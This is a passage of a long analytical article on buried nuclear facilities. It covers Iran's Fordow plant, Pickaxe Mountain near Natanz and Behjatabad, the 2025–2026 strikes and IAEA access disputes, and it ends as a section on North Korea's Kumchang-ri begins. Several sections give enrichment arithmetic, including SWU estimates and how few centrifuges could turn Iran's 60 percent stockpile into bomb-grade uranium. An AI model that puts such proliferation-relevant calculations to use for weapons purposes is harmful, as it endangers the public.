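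They assumed that each of 3,000 centrifuges would deliver 0.6 to 0.7 SWU a year, roughly the average they had derived for Natanz in 2009. They also assumed that Iran would start with natural uranium and leave 0.5 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Leaving that much uses more uranium but less centrifuge time, which suits a country with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges. By the standard enrichment equations, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent then takes about 154 SWU and 424 kilograms of natural uranium. At 0.65 SWU per centrifuge, the plant delivers 1,950 SWU a year, enough for about 12.7 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium.

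Albright and Brannan estimated that a bomb needs 15 to 25 kilograms of uranium, depending on the design, plus up to 20 percent for manufacturing losses. Their low estimate of Fordow's output therefore falls just short of one crude bomb a year. They thought new centrifuges at Fordow would more likely reach 1.0 to 1.5 SWU, which would produce 20 to 30 kilograms a year, enough for about one bomb.

Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, put the output at only 0.44 SWU per machine. They explained in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (2009) that they had used the IAEA's calibrated measurements at Natanz rather than Iran's logbooks. For the year to the end of October 2009, Iran estimated that Natanz had produced 924 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, while the agency measured 814.

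| Estimate | SWU per centrifuge per year | Whole plant, SWU per year | Weapons-grade uranium per year, starting from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzashka and Oelrich | 0.44 | 1,320 | about 9 kg |
| Albright and Brannan, low | 0.6–0.7 | 1,800–2,100 | 12–14 kg |
| Albright and Brannan, likelier | 1.0–1.5 | 3,000–4,500 | 20–30 kg |
| Andreas Persbo, on Arms Control Wonk | about 2.2 | about 6,600 | 34–39 kg |

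The 9 kilograms in the top row combines Barzashka and Oelrich's output per machine with Albright and Brannan's assumption about waste. That implies a bomb every two or three years. According to Albright and Brannan, Barzashka and Oelrich had estimated that a bomb would take four years starting from natural uranium, which implies more enriched uranium per bomb or less uranium-235 left in the waste. The bottom row comes from Arms Control Wonk's *Parallel fuel cycles* (2009), in which Persbo gave only the kilograms. His figures work out to about 2.2 SWU per machine, five times Barzashka and Oelrich's estimate for Natanz.

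Albright and Brannan objected that many of the machines in the inspectors' count were idle or broken. From June to October 2009, Natanz kept producing 2.75 kilograms of enriched gas a day while the number of running centrifuges fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Barzashka and Oelrich answered that these production figures came from the logbooks. By the calibrated measurements, output per machine had risen only from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU. Barzashka and Oelrich's figure better described what Iran could do in 2009, but Albright and Brannan reasonably argued that a state building a plant for 2011 would plan on improving. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) estimated that Iran would have to quadruple the centrifuges' current output to match the American claim.

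Fordow was still too small to make sense as a fuel plant. By Albright and Hinderstein's figures for the reactors Iran had planned, one 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 SWU a year. Even at 4,500 SWU a year, Fordow would have taken about 22 years to make one year's fuel for it.

### The argument that it was too small for a bomb as well

Barzashka and Oelrich went further than other critics and argued that Fordow was also poorly suited to making weapons. To use it secretly, Iran would have needed uranium gas, and its only known factory for making that gas, at Esfahan, was under inspection. Persbo estimated that Fordow would need 18 to 40 metric tons a year, or 7 to 16 percent of the Esfahan factory's capacity, and thought inspectors were almost certain to notice a diversion on that scale. Iran would therefore have needed a secret gas factory, and American officials had mentioned none.

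If Iran instead decided to make a bomb openly, it would have to finish before other countries could respond. In November 2009 Natanz had almost 8,700 installed centrifuges, nearly three times as many as Fordow would hold. Barzashka and Oelrich thought Iran might do better to expel the inspectors and use Natanz. They concluded that Fordow made most sense as one of several planned plants. Iran's announcement of ten more plants a few days after they published seemed to support this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* conceded that it was "getting harder and harder to give Iran the benefit of the doubt."

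Albright and Brannan replied that Natanz might not last long enough to enrich the uranium for a weapon, because an enemy would probably bomb it as soon as Iran expelled the inspectors. Fordow was slower but could survive everything except damage to its entrances, which made it more useful to a state that expected discovery. By their argument, the protection Iran gave as its reason for building so deep was also a reason for suspicion.

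### The weapons-plant reading

The archive that Israel seized supports the view that Iran first designed Fordow to make bomb material. Albright and colleagues published an undated draft agreement, probably from 2001, under which the Atomic Energy Organization would supply 3 percent enriched uranium and the Defense Ministry would take over enriching it "from 3% to over 90%." Starting at 3 percent skips most of the enrichment work and roughly triples what a plant of Fordow's size can make. According to Israeli officials, another document gives the plant's planned output as 45 kilograms a year of weapons-grade uranium gas, which contains about 30 kilograms of uranium, enough for one or two bombs. Fordow was large enough for these plans because another plant would do the early enrichment.

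Drawings from the same archive show features meant to keep a bomb blast at the tunnel entrance from traveling inside. Designers of a peaceful plant would have wanted the same features if they feared an attack.

Albright and colleagues also reported that, in October 2009, inspectors found that the pipes in one hall fit Iran's declaration, while in the other hall workers were tearing out pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the uranium into gas. Two weeks later all the pipes in that hall were gone. Highly enriched uranium has to go in small containers, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction, so a hall fed with it needs less space than one fed with natural uranium. Several inspectors suspected that Iran had built the hall for the last steps to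 weapons grade and was hurriedly converting it.

This is the best evidence about Iran's purpose in 2009, as opposed to 2002, but it is not conclusive. In its report that November, the IAEA did not mention the stripped hall and stated that the plant matched the design information Iran had submitted. ElBaradei, then head of the agency, told *The New York Times* that Fordow was "nothing to be worried about" and described it as a bunker to protect things. Albright and colleagues also discuss a drawing, reportedly from 2007, that shows cascades for low-enriched uranium. They suggest that Iran may have prepared it as a cover story or kept two designs. Both explanations are possible but speculative.

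The archive covers the period up to about 2003, when Iran reorganized the Amad Plan. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, and the US government said in September 2009 that Fordow did not by itself contradict this. Iran may have started the plant for weapons and then kept it because it was useful and the digging was nearly finished. If so, Salehi could have been sincere when he cited threats in 2009, even though the site's origins were not peaceful. But Iran never told the IAEA about those origins.

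### Insurance, deterrence and recovery

The case that Fordow was insurance against an attack on Natanz is stronger than critics usually allow. In 2007 Natanz was Iran's only large enrichment plant. Every air force in the region knew where it was, and its roof was too thin to stop the heaviest bombs. In its letter of October 2009, Iran promised only that enrichment would not stop, and did not claim that Fordow could replace Natanz. A plant with 3,000 machines, about 6 percent of the number planned for Natanz, could keep engineers working and their skills intact until Iran rebuilt. Iran had called Fordow a pilot plant from the start. On this reading, its small size is not suspicious, and its secrecy was an added protection.

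The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* raised a difficulty with the idea that Fordow protected Natanz by deterrence. An enemy would bomb Natanz because of its military potential, not because it made reactor fuel. A backup could discourage that attack only if it preserved the military potential, which would require enough capacity to make bomb material quickly. The deterrence argument therefore assumes that Iran's enemies would see Fordow as a route to a bomb.

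According to the same analysis, one point in Iran's favor was that inspectors with access to Fordow, or to any of the ten plants Iran had announced, would detect bomb-making there, so Iran could not secretly use the sites for weapons. The danger would then shift from a secret plant to a sudden dash for a bomb at known plants after a crisis in which Iran expelled the inspectors.

The peace researcher Paul Rogers gives the most persuasive account of what Fordow became. In *Iran* (2012), he argued that the plant was a core part of Iran's ability to recover from an attack. Iran might not have decided to build a weapon, he wrote, but it was determined to develop its nuclear industry and expected an Israeli attack to do widespread damage. If Fordow survived, Iran could, if it chose, quickly go on to the other elements of a weapons program at dispersed sites. Rogers also noted that the stock of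 20 percent enriched uranium Iran could use to build a bomb quickly had recently fallen, because Iran was turning some of it into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. He did not think this fit a government trying to get a weapon as fast as possible.

On Rogers's account, Iran was unlikely to make a bomb if nobody attacked it but much more likely to make one after an attack, and Fordow made that threat credible. Israel could reasonably object that it would be living under a permanent threat, and Iran could just as reasonably reply that the threat applied only to anyone who bombed it.

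### From 5 percent to 60 percent

Iran kept changing Fordow's declared purpose. In October 2009 it told the IAEA that all 16 cascades would enrich uranium to less than 5 percent. In September 2010 it cut that to the eight cascades in one hall and set aside the other hall for research on advanced centrifuges. In June 2011 it said the plant would enrich to 20 percent, and by early 2012 it had declared that Fordow would produce uranium enriched to both 3.5 and 20 percent. Albright and colleagues took these revisions as a sign that Iran was searching for a civilian purpose the plant had never had.

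A backup for Natanz did not need to enrich uranium to 20 percent, which brought it much closer to weapons grade, though governments do change their plans and Iran had a research reactor that ran on 20 percent uranium. By early 2014 Iran had installed some 2,700 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow and was using 696 of them to enrich to that level.

Inspectors recorded each of these steps. On their first visit, Iran let them into every part of the plant, where they photographed the pipes, took samples and checked the layout against Iran's description. The IAEA declared the site subject to regular inspection from then on. The agency learned much more than it had during the years of secrecy, but it learned more about what Fordow was doing than about why Iran had built it. It asked to meet the project manager and the designers and to see the original drawings, and it never reached agreement with Iran on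 when the project began or what the plant's first purpose had been.

### The "zone of immunity"

In late 2011 and early 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity." He worried less about when Iran would have its first bomb than about when enough of its enrichment program would be inside the mountain that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. After that, in his view, Iran could build a bomb whenever it liked, and Israel would have to rely on the United States. Israel therefore had to decide whether to attack while it still could, even if Iran had not yet decided whether to build a bomb.

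Barak's argument depended on Israel's ability to strike the plant and hardly at all on Iran's intentions. An Israeli who believed every word of the 2009 letters could still have accepted it. Burying the plant had lowered the chance that a strike would succeed, and inspectors could not raise that chance by reporting that the plant was enriching uranium to only 20 percent.

Rogers agreed with much of this, though he opposed an attack. He wrote that Israel's penetrating bombs could not do irreversible damage to Fordow and that time was on Iran's side. Because Israel could not be sure of destroying Fordow, any Israeli attack would have to target Iran's whole nuclear and missile program. He thought this made an attack less likely but warned that Israeli frustration could still lead to one. Hardening had ruled out a small strike like the one on Osirak, so Israel could attack only by starting a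 major war.

Only Israel's window for an attack was closing. The United States had just begun to receive the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, or GBU-57, a 13.6-metric-ton bomb that carries 2.4 tons of explosive. Rogers called it the only conventional weapon then able to put Fordow at serious risk. The Obama administration could wait longer than Israel, and it pressed Israel for restraint. Several retired and serving Israeli security chiefs also argued against attacking. Israel did not attack in 2012, and Iran and the six powers negotiated an interim agreement the following year.

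If Israel had acted on Barak's argument, it would have attacked a plant under inspection because of what Iran might do there later. That is preventive war, and a government could use the same reasoning against any protected site in a hostile country. Barak's supporters could answer that Fordow was different because Iran had hidden it for years and had recently moved its most advanced enrichment there.

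### The 2015 deal

The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, left the Fordow plant in place but restricted what Iran could do there. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or keep nuclear material at the site for 15 years, and to turn the plant into a research center under IAEA monitoring. One wing kept 1,044 centrifuges, according to NTI, and the other had none. Iran worked with Russia to use a few of the remaining centrifuges to separate non-radioactive isotopes.

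American negotiators wanted Iran to close Fordow but could not persuade it to. Albright and colleagues called the result a failure because Iran could resume enrichment fairly quickly in a plant with no credible civilian purpose. Supporters of the deal could answer that the rock matters less when there is nothing under it worth bombing, and that inspectors would see new centrifuges or uranium arriving. The terms came closer than anything else in Fordow's history to separating protection from preparation, because Iran kept the tunnel, which was all its stated reason required, but gave up enrichment there.

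Iran's concession at Fordow was easier to reverse than the tunnel. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, began enriching to 20 percent there in January 2021, and in November 2022 began making 60 percent uranium there as well as at Natanz. By then Iran had also installed faster IR-6 centrifuges. It could cite real sabotage at Natanz as a reason to move sensitive work somewhere safer. But its most deeply protected plant was now making uranium close to weapons grade, as Barak had feared.

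### The June 2025 bombing

Four days after Israel's June 2025 campaign began, Nephew (2025) wrote in *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant* that Israel could not prevent an Iranian bomb without eliminating Fordow, and that eliminating it would not be enough. Iran reported Israeli attacks on the site on 13 and 16 June. On 22 June six American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on it, according to the encyclopedia article *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*. Together they weighed about 163 metric tons.

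General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterward that the bombers had aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete before the attack, and the first bomb at each was meant to blow the cover off so that others could follow it down. Even the heaviest conventional bombs therefore relied on openings built to supply air to the people and machines underground.

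Fordow's depth made it immune to Israeli attack but not to an American one. In 2012, Rogers expected the United States to need an all-out assault, probably lasting days or weeks, to overcome Iran's protection. The attack on Fordow took one night, although Israel had already been bombing Iran for nine days. Israel could have decided alone to attack a shallow plant, but Fordow's depth brought the United States into the war.

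Nobody from outside Iran has examined the damage from inside the plant. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that Fordow had suffered "very significant damage," and Albright's institute judged that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all the centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment sites, Iran International reported. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Within days journalists obtained a preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at closer to two years.

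These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A bomb can wreck the centrifuge halls at Fordow without delaying a nuclear weapon for long if Iran still has uranium and can enrich it elsewhere. Just before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA has not been able to verify this stockpile since. In March 2026 Grossi said he believed a significant part of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

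According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Grossi told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged sites since June 2025. So far, Fordow has not served as the recovery plant that Rogers described. Sources disagree on whether it was among the sites hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

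On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He said the IAEA's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. The agency has its own duty to account for the uranium, but if it published a finding that some of the halls at Fordow had survived, the United States would know where to aim next. The IAEA cannot remove that risk by promising secrecy, since its reports to member governments regularly reach the press.

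Iran had meanwhile repeated part of the 2009 sequence by declaring another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June but never did. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

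## Pickaxe Mountain: tunnels that inspectors have not entered

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked an aboveground building at Natanz where Iran meant to assemble advanced centrifuges. Iran played the incident down, and Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for its Atomic Energy Organization, said the workshop was not in operation. *Mysterious Fire and Explosion in the New Natanz Advanced Centrifuge Assembly Facility*, from David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, traced the fire to the new assembly workshop. Iran later called the fire sabotage and said the damage could slow its work on advanced centrifuges.

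The Algemeiner's *Iran Building New Production Hall for Centrifuges in Mountains Near Natanz* (2020) reports that on 8 September Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the organization, said on state television that Iran had begun building a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz" because of the sabotage. The mountain, Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about two kilometers south of the Natanz plant, and Western analysts call it Pickaxe Mountain. No inspector has been inside it.

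Iran dug at Natanz and Fordow because it expected an attack, but it dug at Pickaxe Mountain after an attack had already happened. Even a peaceful government would then have wanted its next workshop in a safer place, so the decision to dig is very weak evidence of motive. The size of the tunnels and Iran's answers to the IAEA are better evidence.

### What Iran told the IAEA

Ten weeks after the explosion, Iran announced this site itself, which it had not done with Natanz or Fordow. In October 2020 Grossi confirmed that construction had started and said the new plant seemed to replace the wrecked one, according to RFE/RL's *UN Watchdog Confirms New Construction At Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility* (2020).

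Iran's stated purpose for the site then became broader and vaguer. In April 2021, the month an explosion cut power to the underground halls at Natanz, Salehi said Iran was working around the clock to move "all our sensitive halls" into the mountain, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. That could include enrichment halls as well as an assembly workshop. Iran also told the IAEA in 2021 that it intended to carry out nuclear activities at the site. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that the agency had heard nothing more about the purpose by July 2026. By November 2026 Iran was saying that no nuclear activity took place there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026).

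These statements are compatible if Iran meant only that it would assemble centrifuges and had not yet begun. In that case it also has a respectable legal argument, because basic safeguards cover nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and a workshop full of empty centrifuges contains no nuclear material. Kamalvandi argued along these lines in June 2022, after *The New York Times* reported a "vast tunnel network" south of Natanz. He said Iran had no duty to report underground workshops or other passive defense measures but had told the agency about them anyway, according to Press TV's *AEOI Spox* (2022). The Additional Protocol does require states to list the places where they assemble centrifuges, but Iran had stopped applying it in February 2021. On the same date, Iran stopped applying Modified Code 3.1, the early-notice rule, for the second time. It then told the agency that it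 had no plan to build a new nuclear facility in the near future, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

Pickaxe Mountain is not among the 22 nuclear facilities that Iran has declared. If Iran plans only an assembly workshop there, the omission breaks no basic safeguards rule. If Iran has decided to enrich uranium there, the IAEA holds that it should already have declared this, while the older 180-day rule would let it declare later. Only Iran can settle which case applies. Grossi said in April 2025 that when the agency asked what the tunnels were for, Iran replied that "it's none of your business." He did not want to speculate about Iran's intentions, but he said nobody could rule out the storage of undeclared material there, Al-Monitor (2025) reported.

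President Masoud Pezeshkian sounded more open on 26 September 2025, when he said that satellite images could not establish what was happening at the site and that IAEA inspectors should come and check, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He was right about the images, but his government did not let the inspectors in. A law he had signed in July suspended cooperation with the agency. An agreement reached in Cairo on 9 September set out how inspections would resume, but it covered only declared facilities, and Iran canceled it on 20 November.

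### Depth and floor space

Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022), in *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex*, judged that the halls would lie deeper than those at Fordow and that the mountain had room for far more floor space than the wrecked building. A common estimate puts the halls 80 to 100 meters down. CSIS gives this figure little weight because it is based on the amount of rock piled outside. Two 500-meter tunnels that start at the same height, one climbing at 5 percent and the other descending at 5 percent, would produce the same amount of rock, but the halls at their ends would differ in height by 50 meters, at least half the estimated depth.

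The GBU-57 bomb can reportedly reach 60 meters into the ground before it explodes. *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (Vujanovic, 2026) notes that the halls may therefore be out of its reach, unless Iran has left an opening like the ventilation shafts that American bombers used at Fordow. CSIS could not tell whether the shafts at Pickaxe Mountain are a similar weakness, and it expected Iran to have learned from that attack.

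The tunnels' depth makes sense only as protection from the heaviest bombs. A few meters of concrete would stop a drone, and a hundred meters of rock does little against sabotage, as the damage to the buried halls at Natanz showed. Grossi recalled in September 2026 that Iran had said it would put everything in tunnels inside a mountain, and that the site was going to be "protected from attacks" (Hindustan Times, *UN nuclear watchdog spots construction activity at Iran's suspected nuclear site*, 2026). Iran was therefore preparing for a worse attack than the one it had suffered, and a worse attack came in June 2025.

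Protection from air raids does not explain the amount of floor space. Salehi had promised a larger hall, but the tunnels may have room for much more than assembly. In April 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that Iran had installed about 6,000 advanced centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow over the previous year, all made without IAEA monitoring. The institute thought Iran could secretly install a few thousand more in the mountain. Iran may equally have wanted space for other workshops, as Salehi's remark about sensitive halls suggests.

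A smaller set of tunnels lies nearby. The Institute for Science and International Security first reported them in 2007, and Iran has never explained their purpose. They seemed dormant for more than a decade, but Iran has since strengthened their entrances. In a review five months after the June 2025 war, the institute suggested that this might protect the tunnels from attack or make it harder for inspectors to get in, and a photograph of a blocked entrance is consistent with both explanations.

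### Six years of satellite images

Joseph Rodgers and Douglas Comstock of CSIS published the most thorough outside study of the site on 9 September 2026. They compared six years of images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite that works at night and through cloud. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the signal back, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. Differences in brightness between dates therefore show where something has changed. Rodgers and Comstock also compared optical images from Sentinel-2 and checked the results against much sharper commercial photographs from 9 July and 9 August 2026.

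They found three phases of activity at the five main points of the site and on the roads between them:

- **2020 to April 2024:** Iran built heavily, and the area of bare soil grew, probably because crews were cutting roads.
- **April 2024 to January 2026:** Little changed, apart from some work in late 2025.
- **January 2026 onward:** The radar picked up heavy use of every road at once and more hard surfaces near the tunnel entrances, while the area of bare soil shrank. It was the most activity of this kind since Iran first built the site.

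Rodgers and Comstock inferred that crews had stopped digging and were probably building inside. The July photographs support this. Fresh concrete covered roads and the ground outside the tunnels, and workers had flattened or removed heaps of excavated rock. The southern and eastern entrances were more heavily protected than in September 2025. The entrance tunnels bend in a U, which could keep a missile from flying straight in and would weaken a blast before it reached the halls.

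The study can neither confirm nor refute the claim that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain. Rodgers and Comstock doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there, because construction had not stopped, security inside the site had not increased, and they saw only construction vehicles. They also said that outsiders would need to watch the site daily to learn its routine. Their method detects changes to the ground, so it might miss trucks carrying crated centrifuges over existing roads for a few nights.

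Analysts had already disagreed about whether Iran sped up construction after the June 2025 bombing. An earlier CSIS study compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and concluded that it had. Iran had completed a security wall around the whole site and was extending two entrances and covering them with gravel and sand. *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) described the work in the same months as the late stages of a project that Iran was neither enlarging nor speeding up. The longer radar record partly supports this second view, since it places those months in the quiet period.

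The 2026 surge in work at the site is undisputed, and it began before the war. In February the Institute for Science and International Security reported a rush to protect the site from an expected American or Israeli air attack, according to The Jerusalem Post. The timing fits Iran's stated reason, but it would also fit Iran having something new to protect there.

### Why a few centrifuges would be enough

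The claim about centrifuges matters more in 2026 than it would have in 2020, because Iran has since built up a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA can no longer locate. Very little work remains to raise it to 90 percent. If the waste keeps 20 percent uranium-235, the amount of weapons-grade uranium is:

440.9 kg × (60 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) ≈ 252 kg

By the standard equations, each of those kilograms takes about 2.2 SWU, against roughly 154 for a kilogram made from natural uranium. Twenty-five kilograms, enough for one bomb, takes about 56 SWU. A thousand of Iran's oldest centrifuges, at 0.65 SWU a year each, could do that in about a month. In practice it would take longer, because Iran would first have to set up the machines and bring in the uranium. It would then have to turn the product into metal and build a weapon.

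In 2009 analysts could argue that Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges were too few for a practical bomb plant. That argument would not work for Pickaxe Mountain, because a small enrichment plant beside a centrifuge assembly workshop would be enough to serve as one. From outside, the site could look like only a workshop.

Norman, Peled and Ward reported that Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war. Western agencies had followed the transfers since that autumn, according to *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026). Israel also believes that Iran keeps part of its enriched uranium there, according to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026). Grossi, however, had said in March that he thought a significant part was at Isfahan.

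Israel's claim deserves some weight because Israel has known a lot about Iran's nuclear program, as its capture of the archive showed. But its government also wants the United States to attack again, and nobody has published the evidence. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium at Natanz in 2009, but the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021, so it cannot check whether thousands are missing from somewhere else. Even if Israel is right, machines in storage do not enrich uranium, and Iran might have moved them there because the United States had just bombed the places where it used to keep them.

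### Nuclear sites in the war of 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA stopped its inspections. Early attacks damaged the entrances to the underground plant at Natanz. Iran reported further attacks on the site on 12 and 21 March, and the agency saw damage to other buildings there that had no nuclear function. An attack on 27 March severely damaged the plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

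Iran also reported four attacks on the site of its Bushehr power reactor between 4 March and 27 April. The agency saw damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Inspectors visit Bushehr regularly. They returned on 1 June, and it was the only declared site they entered that spring.

On 17 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program." Grossi said inspections would follow and pointed out that both presidents had signed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued at a high rate while the memorandum was in force, according to CSIS. This broke the promise if the status quo meant the buildings as they stood, but not if it meant the work already under way, and Iran could fairly have claimed the second. The lull ended within weeks, and by 21 July Trump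 was announcing heavier strikes.

Attackers have hit the Natanz site, two kilometers away, in both wars but have not struck Pickaxe Mountain. Khaama Press' *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain* reported that the mountain had still not been targeted by late November. No report of a strike on it had appeared by early December, when American forces were striking Iranian air defenses during the heaviest fighting in months around the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*.

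### Threats without a strike

In 2022 the Biden administration had been following the tunnel work for more than a year and was "not especially alarmed," according to the *New York Times* report that prompted Kamalvandi's reply. Iran was then digging in much the same place as in 2026 and giving the same explanation, but it did not yet have hundreds of kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium unaccounted for.

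President Trump began threatening the site in mid-July 2026. On 21 July he said the United States would hit it "pretty soon." On 9 September, the day CSIS published its study, he told a rally that "there's a little activity at Pickaxe" and advised Iran not to "get cute." The next day *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) linked new work at a New Mexico test site for underground targets to a possible attack on the mountain. Trump repeated the threat on 10 November.

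On 26 November he told reporters in Florida, "We would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain, but we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). The strike would come only if the United States resumed its campaign, and he did not say that the campaign would resume. Still, he was threatening to bomb a site because of what it could hold, which was similar to Ehud Barak's reasoning about Fordow and the "zone of immunity" in 2012.

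Ben-Yishai gave three reasons why nobody had yet attacked: a strike would require proof of nuclear activity, the United States needed to rebuild its stock of bunker bombs, and the bombs would have to be accurate to within meters. Trump's November remark suggests that he no longer thinks proof is necessary, but the other two obstacles are real. CSIS thought the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the tunnel entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan in June 2025. That would shut Iran out of the halls for a while without destroying what is in them. The threat of such a strike may be why Iran has spent 2026 strengthening the entrances.

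### Iran's argument for digging

Iran can make a strong case that it is burying its plants for defense. The IAEA's member states have twice resolved that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. Natanz and Fordow had inspectors, cameras and declared accounts, and the United States bombed both. The only large site near Natanz that the attackers left alone is Pickaxe Mountain, which inspectors have never entered. An Iranian planner could easily conclude that depth and uncertainty protect a site from bombs and that inspection does not.

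Iranian officials go further and accuse the IAEA of helping the attackers. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. On 9 September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. A Foreign Ministry spokesman then accused Grossi of turning technical reports into a justification for war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff, which can only strengthen the suspicion that anything Iran reveals will be used to choose targets.

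The fear that inspections could help an attacker is reasonable for the inside of the mountain. CSIS inferred from the precision of the Fordow raid that the attackers knew the plant's layout in detail, perhaps from blueprints. An inspector who walked through Pickaxe Mountain would learn where the halls and air shafts are, and that information would be useful to an attacker.

But this argument justifies burying the site better than it justifies refusing to explain it. Grossi got the answer "none of your business" in April 2025, two months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's inspected enrichment plants, so those raids cannot explain the refusal. Earlier sabotage at several sites may explain why Iran wanted to hide the layout, but not why it could not say in a sentence what the halls were for. The IAEA has also offered compromises. In February 2026, it proposed to examine the design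 of Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan in Tehran before visiting the site, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors could start the same way with Pickaxe Mountain.

When Iran wrote in February 2026 that continuing threats ruled out normal safeguards, Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats." The threats were real, but he had a point, since nearly every state that inspectors worry about has an enemy it could cite. By late February Iran had admitted inspectors to every declared facility that the 2025 attacks had spared, except an unfinished reactor that held no nuclear material. It kept them out of the damaged sites, and they had never had access to the Pickaxe Mountain tunnels.

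### Behjatabad

Iran has meanwhile started digging at a new site, Behjatabad, between the Isfahan nuclear site and Pickaxe Mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security found the first signs of construction in satellite images from 7 to 12 December 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show*. Activity appeared at one tunnel area around 3 April 2026, during the war, and at another on 12 June. In November Iran was building an outer security barrier that would enclose about 5,000 hectares.

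The institute called the pace unusual. It thought the site might serve military purposes, such as missiles or other major weapons, but could not rule out a nuclear one. Iran has built several underground facilities of this kind, and a new missile base would be unsurprising after two wars in which its enemies bombed almost every target they could find. Before the attacks on Natanz and Fordow, inspectors could have asked about a nuclear purpose with some hope of an answer, but now the best outside evidence about Behjatabad is a fence and some piles of rock.

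## Kumchang-ri: a suspected North Korean site that proved empty

Excavated rock was also much of the evidence against Kumchang-ri, a tunnel site in the mountains of northwestern North Korea that American documents usually spell Kumchang-ni. In 1998 some American analysts concluded that North Korea was building a secret plant there to make plutonium for bombs. After months of bargaining, North Korea let an American team walk through the tunnels in May 1999. The team found bare rock and no equipment.

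### The alarm of August 1998

Plutonium is the main alternative to highly enriched uranium as a bomb material. It forms in a reactor's fuel as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. North Korea had its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States and froze its plutonium work there in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to bomb-making. A hidden second plutonium reactor would have defeated most of the freeze's purpose.

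On 17 August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground complex and believed it was the centerpiece of an effort to revive North Korea's nuclear program, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998). Analysts thought about 15,000 people were building a reactor or a reprocessing plant that would take two to six years to finish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*. National security officials had not yet reached a conclusion.

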